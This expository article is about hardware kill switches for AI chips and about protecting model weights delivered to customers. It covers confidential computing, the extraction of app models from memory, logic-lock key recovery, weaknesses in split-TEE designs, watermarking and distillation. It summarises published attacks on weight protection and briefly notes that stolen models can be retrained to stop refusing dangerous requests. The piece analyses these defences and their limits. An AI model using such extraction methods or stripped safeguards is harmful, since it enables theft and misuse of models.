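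Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but by 12 August Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Suspicion of back doors may have contributed, but China also had other reasons to favour its own chips. Sharma wrote in *'Kill switch'* in November 2026 that there was still no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

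A few days after the summons, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a broader argument against the idea. It calls a built-in kill switch a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the flawed Clipper chip, which gave the American government a way to read encrypted calls.

Petrie's proposed off-switches work as a "deadman's switch", stopping the chip when permission runs out. Nobody can send a command to stop it immediately, and Petrie points out that such a command might never reach a smuggled chip. FlexHEG's tamper response also has no remote trigger. The Clipper chip's back door was mainly for reading users' data, but a licence gives the regulator no such access.

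Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure is still reasonable. An attacker could stop all the chips by destroying every copy of the signing key or by blocking new licences for long enough. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that there is time to restore communications. But each extra copy of a key must be protected, and longer licences give a smuggler more time before the chips stop working.

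Owners may not want the chips to send out data either. With 10,000 blocks, each renewal would involve 160 kilobytes of apparently random numbers, and Petrie accepts that the owners of isolated data centres may worry about data leaking out. Supporters want the designs to be open so that outsiders can check them, but outsiders would also have to check that the factory had followed the design.

Nvidia's statement lists medical scanners, air traffic systems and game consoles among the products that use its processors. A licensing rule would not have to cover most of these products. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

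As an alternative, Nvidia recommended optional software that the user controls. It has since decided to make its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

The political objection is harder to answer with a better design. Ansari notes that remote disablement would give a few chip-producing countries, mainly the United States, power over everyone else's computing. FlexHEG's designers suggest that a group of countries could control the rules together. Nobody has worked out in detail who would belong to the group, or what would happen if a member refused to sign.

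Supporters argue, as they do for tracking, that built-in controls could let companies sell chips more widely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommended publicly funding research and exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. The exemption would appeal mainly to buyers in countries that expect tighter rules.

### Waiting for the new chips

Ansari cites an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, it would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the United States and its allies could lose much of their control over chip manufacturing by about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include a lock.

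Growth in the industry could shorten the wait. Petrie cites research that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would provide half the total after ten months and about 6% after 40 months. But owners of the old chips could still do anything with them that they can do today.

Petrie's firmware version was meant to cover these older chips while the industry developed better hardware. He suggested that owners who refused the update could lose their warranty or find it harder to get permission to buy more chips. These penalties might persuade a large cloud company to install the update, but a smuggler who buys through shell companies has little reason to care about them.

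## Up to 2026: licensed model weights on a customer's hardware

A licensing scheme for chips protects the right to run a machine, but a developer that delivers its model to a customer has to protect the weights, which may be worth far more than the machine. Most developers avoid this problem by keeping the weights in data centres they control and letting customers send queries. But a hospital or an intelligence agency may not be allowed to send its data outside, and a factory may need answers when its Internet connection fails.

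Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its Gemini models on customers' own premises, on Nvidia Blackwell servers with confidential computing. A version for sites with no Internet connection followed in August. The protection is supposed to keep the customer's data private and to keep Google's model secret from the customer, who owns the building where the servers run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) includes this second purpose in its account of trusted computing, where a program's owner may want to hide its workings from the person using it.

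### From an encrypted file to a running model

A delivery could go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random file key and sends the encrypted file.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine and switches the accelerator into its confidential mode.
3. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the main processor and the accelerator, and sends them to the developer's key server.
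4. The server checks the reports and sends the file key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the connection to the accelerator.
6. The accelerator decrypts them and keeps them in its memory while it answers questions.

If a site has no Internet connection, someone has to bring in the file key or install a key server there, and the customer then has another of the developer's secrets to guard.

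| Where the weights are | Form |
|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted with the file key |
| Inside the main processor | Plaintext |
| Main memory | Encrypted by the processor |
| Connection to the accelerator | Encrypted |
| Accelerator's memory | Plaintext on the H100, behind access controls |
| Accelerator's calculating circuits | Plaintext |
| Links between accelerators | Encrypted on Blackwell |

Nvidia relies partly on the H100's memory being in the same package as the processor, where the wires are hard to reach. Asad and Grunseid say that weights in Blackwell's memory are encrypted, but they measured speed and did not audit the security.

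An attacker with a stolen attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could get the key server to send the file key to an ordinary computer, and so may not need to reach any of the plaintext in a protected machine.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the two reports by putting the accelerator's signed statement into the measurements that the Intel processor signs. It can also certify how a model was trained or tested, and it slows common operations by less than 11%. Its threat model includes an attacker who controls the host computer, but excludes side channels, circuit boards placed on the memory connection and swapped accelerators. A customer who wants the weights could try all three of these attacks.

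Another approach is to trust only the accelerator. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that protects the weights itself, even if the computer giving it instructions is hostile. A prototype on a programmable chip ran about 3% slower than an unprotected one. This approach would keep plaintext off the main processor, though the accelerator would still have to withstand attacks by its owner.

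### Encrypted models in phone apps

Phones posed the same problem earlier, because many apps contain small AI models for tasks such as reading bank cards or recognising faces. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found models in 1,468 of them. Of these apps, 602 (41%) did not encrypt them, so anyone could copy the models out of the installation file.

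The other apps stored their models encrypted but had to decrypt them for use. Sun and colleagues ran apps on a phone and copied the decrypted models from memory, often just before the app discarded them. They report success with 66% of the protected apps, but also that the 18 models they extracted appeared in 347 apps, about 40% of the 866 protected apps. The 66% presumably refers to the apps they ran.

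Many app companies bought the same model from a specialist supplier, so a thief could take it from whichever app was easiest to attack. One model, which checks that the camera is looking at a live person, appeared in 81 apps. Some suppliers checked the app's licence before releasing the decryption key, but this check could not protect the model once it was in memory.

### Weights that need a key

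In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) tried to make a model's weights useless without a particular chip, so that the developer could publish them.

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. In a locked neuron, a key bit K decides whether the chip reverses the sum's sign first:

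**output = max(0, (−1)^K × sum)**

If the sum is 3, the output is 3 when K is 0 and 0 when K is 1. The developer trains the network with the key in place, so the weights suit only that pattern of signs. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73% to 80% in tests by Chakraborty and colleagues.

*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed how a customer could recover the key without opening the chip. The customer has the published weights and a chip they can query. Suppose the weights give one neuron's sum as 2x − 6, which is zero when x is 3.

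| Input, x | Output if K = 0 | Output if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The customer changes the input slightly in each direction and sees which change affects the chip's final answer. A real network has many layers, so the attack works through them in order, checking each one before moving on. It recovered every key bit in all 12 tests. It needed the most queries, 122,744, for a 196-bit key in an image-recognition network, and that attack took about 21 minutes. As with the IBM 4758, the attack got round the physical protection using only permitted requests.

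A thief hardly needed the key to use the larger networks. Random wrong keys reduced the accuracy of the same network only from 95.2% to 94.9%. Li, Zhao and colleagues locked at most 196 neurons, which may be why the loss was so much smaller than the one Chakraborty and colleagues found.

Other designs derive the key from manufacturing variations in the hardware. *RBNN* (2021) uses an SRAM PUF, partly because cheaper devices often have no secure place to store a key. The Austrian research centre SCCH (2024) describes encrypting the most important parts of a model for factory machines with a PUF key, so that a copy on another machine gives poor results.

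Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, also tried counting the clock cycles a graphics chip needs for a long series of additions. The count has at most about a million possible values, and it was the same for two different Nvidia products, so it can identify a family of chips but not a single device. Clifford and colleagues say none of their methods provides security on its own. They also exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware, which every paying customer has.

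### Splitting the work with an unprotected accelerator

Before accelerators had a confidential mode, a developer could protect a whole model by running it in the main processor's TEE, but this could make it 50 times slower. Researchers therefore ran only part of the model in the TEE and the rest on an ordinary accelerator.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways of dividing a model between a TEE and an accelerator. The attacker started with a public model similar to the private one, added whatever the accelerator revealed, and trained the result on a limited number of the private model's answers. The stolen copy was 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as one made when the TEE hid everything. With no protection at all, it was 4.24 times as accurate, so dividing the model gave very little protection.

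The problem was that developers had trained the model before dividing it, so private information had already spread through all the weights. Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training the private part. It leaves a public model unchanged on the accelerator and trains small private additions that run only in the TEE. They found that it protected the private part as well as hiding the whole model did, with about a tenth of the computation the earlier splits needed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models in *TEESlice*.

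TEESlice suits a company that adapts a public model, but it does not help a developer that has trained its entire model in secret, because that model has no public part to leave on the accelerator.

Other designs disguise all the weights before sending them out. If X is the input, W the secret weights and R a random mask, the TEE can send W + R to the accelerator and correct the answer afterwards:

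**XW = X(W + R) − XR**

If R is completely random, this hides W well, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE saves nothing. To save work, designers use disguises with a simpler structure, such as reordering the columns of W or multiplying each column by a secret number.

Such a disguise leaves clues. Multiplying the column (2, 4) by 3 gives (6, 12), but the second number is still twice the first. If the developer started from a public model with a column close to (2, 4), an attacker can match the two. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used this kind of clue to make close imitations of models protected by several recent schemes, including three from 2025. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights. A model with no public ancestor should be harder to attack in this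 way.

Zhou and colleagues suggest stronger disguises but tested them only against their existing attack, not against one redesigned to defeat them. Two other papers from 2026 also report weaknesses in split designs. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* breaks ArrowCloak, one of the three schemes from 2025, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* shows weaknesses in masks that the TEE prepares in advance to save time.

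### The price of a confidential accelerator

A confidential accelerator removes the reason for splitting the model, provided it is fast enough. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same Nvidia B200 server with and without protection. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Work | Cost in speed |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, adapted software | under 1% |
| Four accelerators, 2,048-token answers | about 1.5% |
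| Eight accelerators, 2,048-token answers | about 3% |
| Eight accelerators, 256-token answers | about 14% |
| One accelerator, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations themselves, but each command to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 and reduced output by a third. Sending the commands in one bundle avoids most of the delay.

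The 34–39% loss came instead from the accelerator sitting idle while each new token travelled back to the main processor, and a software change fixed this. Encrypting the traffic between accelerators causes a smaller loss, but better software cannot remove it.

Loading the weights is also much slower, but this happens only when the model starts. At the speeds measured in one of the tests, loading 100 gigabytes would take about 29 seconds instead of two.

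Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting a low overhead, and they tested only one server. But they also published the unfavourable results, and they say that Nvidia reports a similarly low overhead. For most customers, speed is probably no longer a good reason to refuse confidential inference.

### Nobody can revoke a copy of the weights

A stolen key is useful only while some other device or company accepts it. A pay-TV control word expires within seconds, and a chip maker can revoke an extracted attestation key.

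Anyone who has stolen weights can run the model without approval on any suitable computer, even one disconnected from the Internet, and make as many copies as they like. Clifford and colleagues mention the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, which Meta had given only to people who accepted its terms. Meta could pursue those who shared the files, but it could not disable the copies.

In this respect, weights are more like a decrypted film than its decryption key. They are also a global secret. Even if every customer's machine has its own key, the keys all protect copies of the same weights, and an attacker needs only one copy. If the developer refuses to renew a customer's licence, a machine that enforces the licence will stop running the model, but an extracted copy will still work.

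The usual reply is that stolen weights soon lose their value because better models appear. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a thief who takes a model on its release day has about four months before others can get something similar for free. This seriously limits the commercial damage, but four months is still about a million times the ten-second life of a control word.

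Four months is also long enough to make an attack profitable. Suppose exclusive use of a model is worth $10 million a month to a competitor. Weights stolen on release day would be worth about $40 million, and a copy taken after three months would still be worth $10 million. The equipment for the recent attacks on server memory cost less than $1,000. Skilled labour would add a great deal to that, but the thief has to succeed only once.

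The four-month estimate is for models in general. A model trained on a company's private records may have no open equivalent for years. The estimate is also of little use for judging the risk of misuse. A thief can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and it stays as dangerous after newer models overtake it. But the theft matters less once an open model can do the same harm.

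A developer could reduce the risk by delivering only models that are at least a few months old. But by then, the customer could download for free an open model that was nearly as good, so the older models would be harder to sell.

### Marked copies

A developer may be unable to recall a stolen copy of its model, but it can give each customer slightly different weights to help identify who leaked it, much as a film studio marks its discs.

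Suppose the developer picks a million weights and raises or lowers each one by 0.001, in a secret pattern s of +1s and −1s that is different for every customer. If a copy appears online, the developer compares it with the original and calculates, for each customer:

**score = average of s × (leaked weight − original weight)**

The guilty customer's pattern gives a score of 0.001, and the other patterns give scores close to zero. Suppose the thief tries to hide the mark by adding random changes ten times as large as the mark. Averaging over a million weights mostly cancels these changes, so they would typically alter the score by 0.01/√1,000,000 = 0.00001, a hundredth of the guilty customer's score.

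Two customers could average their copies, but they would have to extract both first, and each customer's score would still be easy to detect at half its original value. A thief would do better to rearrange the network, retrain it heavily, or use it to train a new model that contains none of the marked weights.

The mark shows which customer's copy leaked, but not whether the customer, an employee or an outside hacker took it. It helps only if the developer can examine the stolen model. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that watermarking cannot prevent someone from using a model in private.

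In DeepAttest, a system by Chen, Fu and colleagues, a TEE checks that a model contains the right mark for that device before letting it run. This stops a customer from running an unapproved model on protected hardware, but a thief can run a stolen model on a computer that makes no such check.

### Copying the answers

A customer can also copy much of what a model does without extracting its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Even a chip that protects its secrets perfectly cannot prevent this, because it must give the customer answers to be useful.

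Recovering the exact weights this way is much harder. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that the best available method needed more than two million questions to reconstruct part of a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons. An imitation needs far less precision. According to Zhang and colleagues, when a TEE hides the whole model, an attack usually takes tens of thousands of questions and produces an inaccurate copy. They studied models that return only a label, such as the name of an object in a picture. Each answer from a language model reveals more, since it contains whole sentences and often the model's reasoning.

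A developer that runs its own service can limit each account's use and look for suspicious patterns, but it may see nothing when the model runs on a customer's premises. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a protected server with eight accelerators produced about 2,500 tokens a second. At that rate, the customer could save over 200 million tokens a day as training material.

The software in the TEE could count questions and stop answering at a limit, just as a smart card can limit the use of its key. But a limit low enough to stop a patient copier would also inconvenience honest customers. The developer would need to know what the customer was asking to tell copying from ordinary work, but customers buy these systems partly to keep that private.

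### Whose building?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professional hackers who work alone. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them, whereas delivering a model to customers puts the weights on more systems and gives more people access.

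The chance of a leak rises greatly with the number of sites, even if each site is equally secure. If each has a 1% chance of a leak in any year, independently of the others, three data centres have about a 3% chance of at least one leak that year. With 50 customer sites, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

RAND also recommends confidential computing, but as one layer among several. In the developer's data centre, an attacker who defeats it still has to get past guards, colleagues and network monitoring. On the customer's premises, the customer controls those other layers, so a customer who attacks the system has only confidential computing to defeat.

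Because model weights are large, developers can also slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. If a model takes up a terabyte and only a gigabyte an hour can leave, copying it takes about six weeks, which gives the company time to notice. The limit doesn't protect weights on a customer's hardware, because a customer who has extracted them can carry them out on a disk.

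A defence ministry's isolated data centre may be better protected against foreign spies than an AI company's offices. If the developer trusts the ministry and mainly fears outsiders, delivering the weights there could be reasonable. Another AI company might also have good security, but it would have the most to gain from copying the weights.

The developer could also put its own locked and guarded machines in the customer's building. The customer's data would stay on site, and nobody could open a server without the developer's staff present. This would cost more than sending an encrypted file, and a government might refuse to let a foreign company's guards into its data centre.
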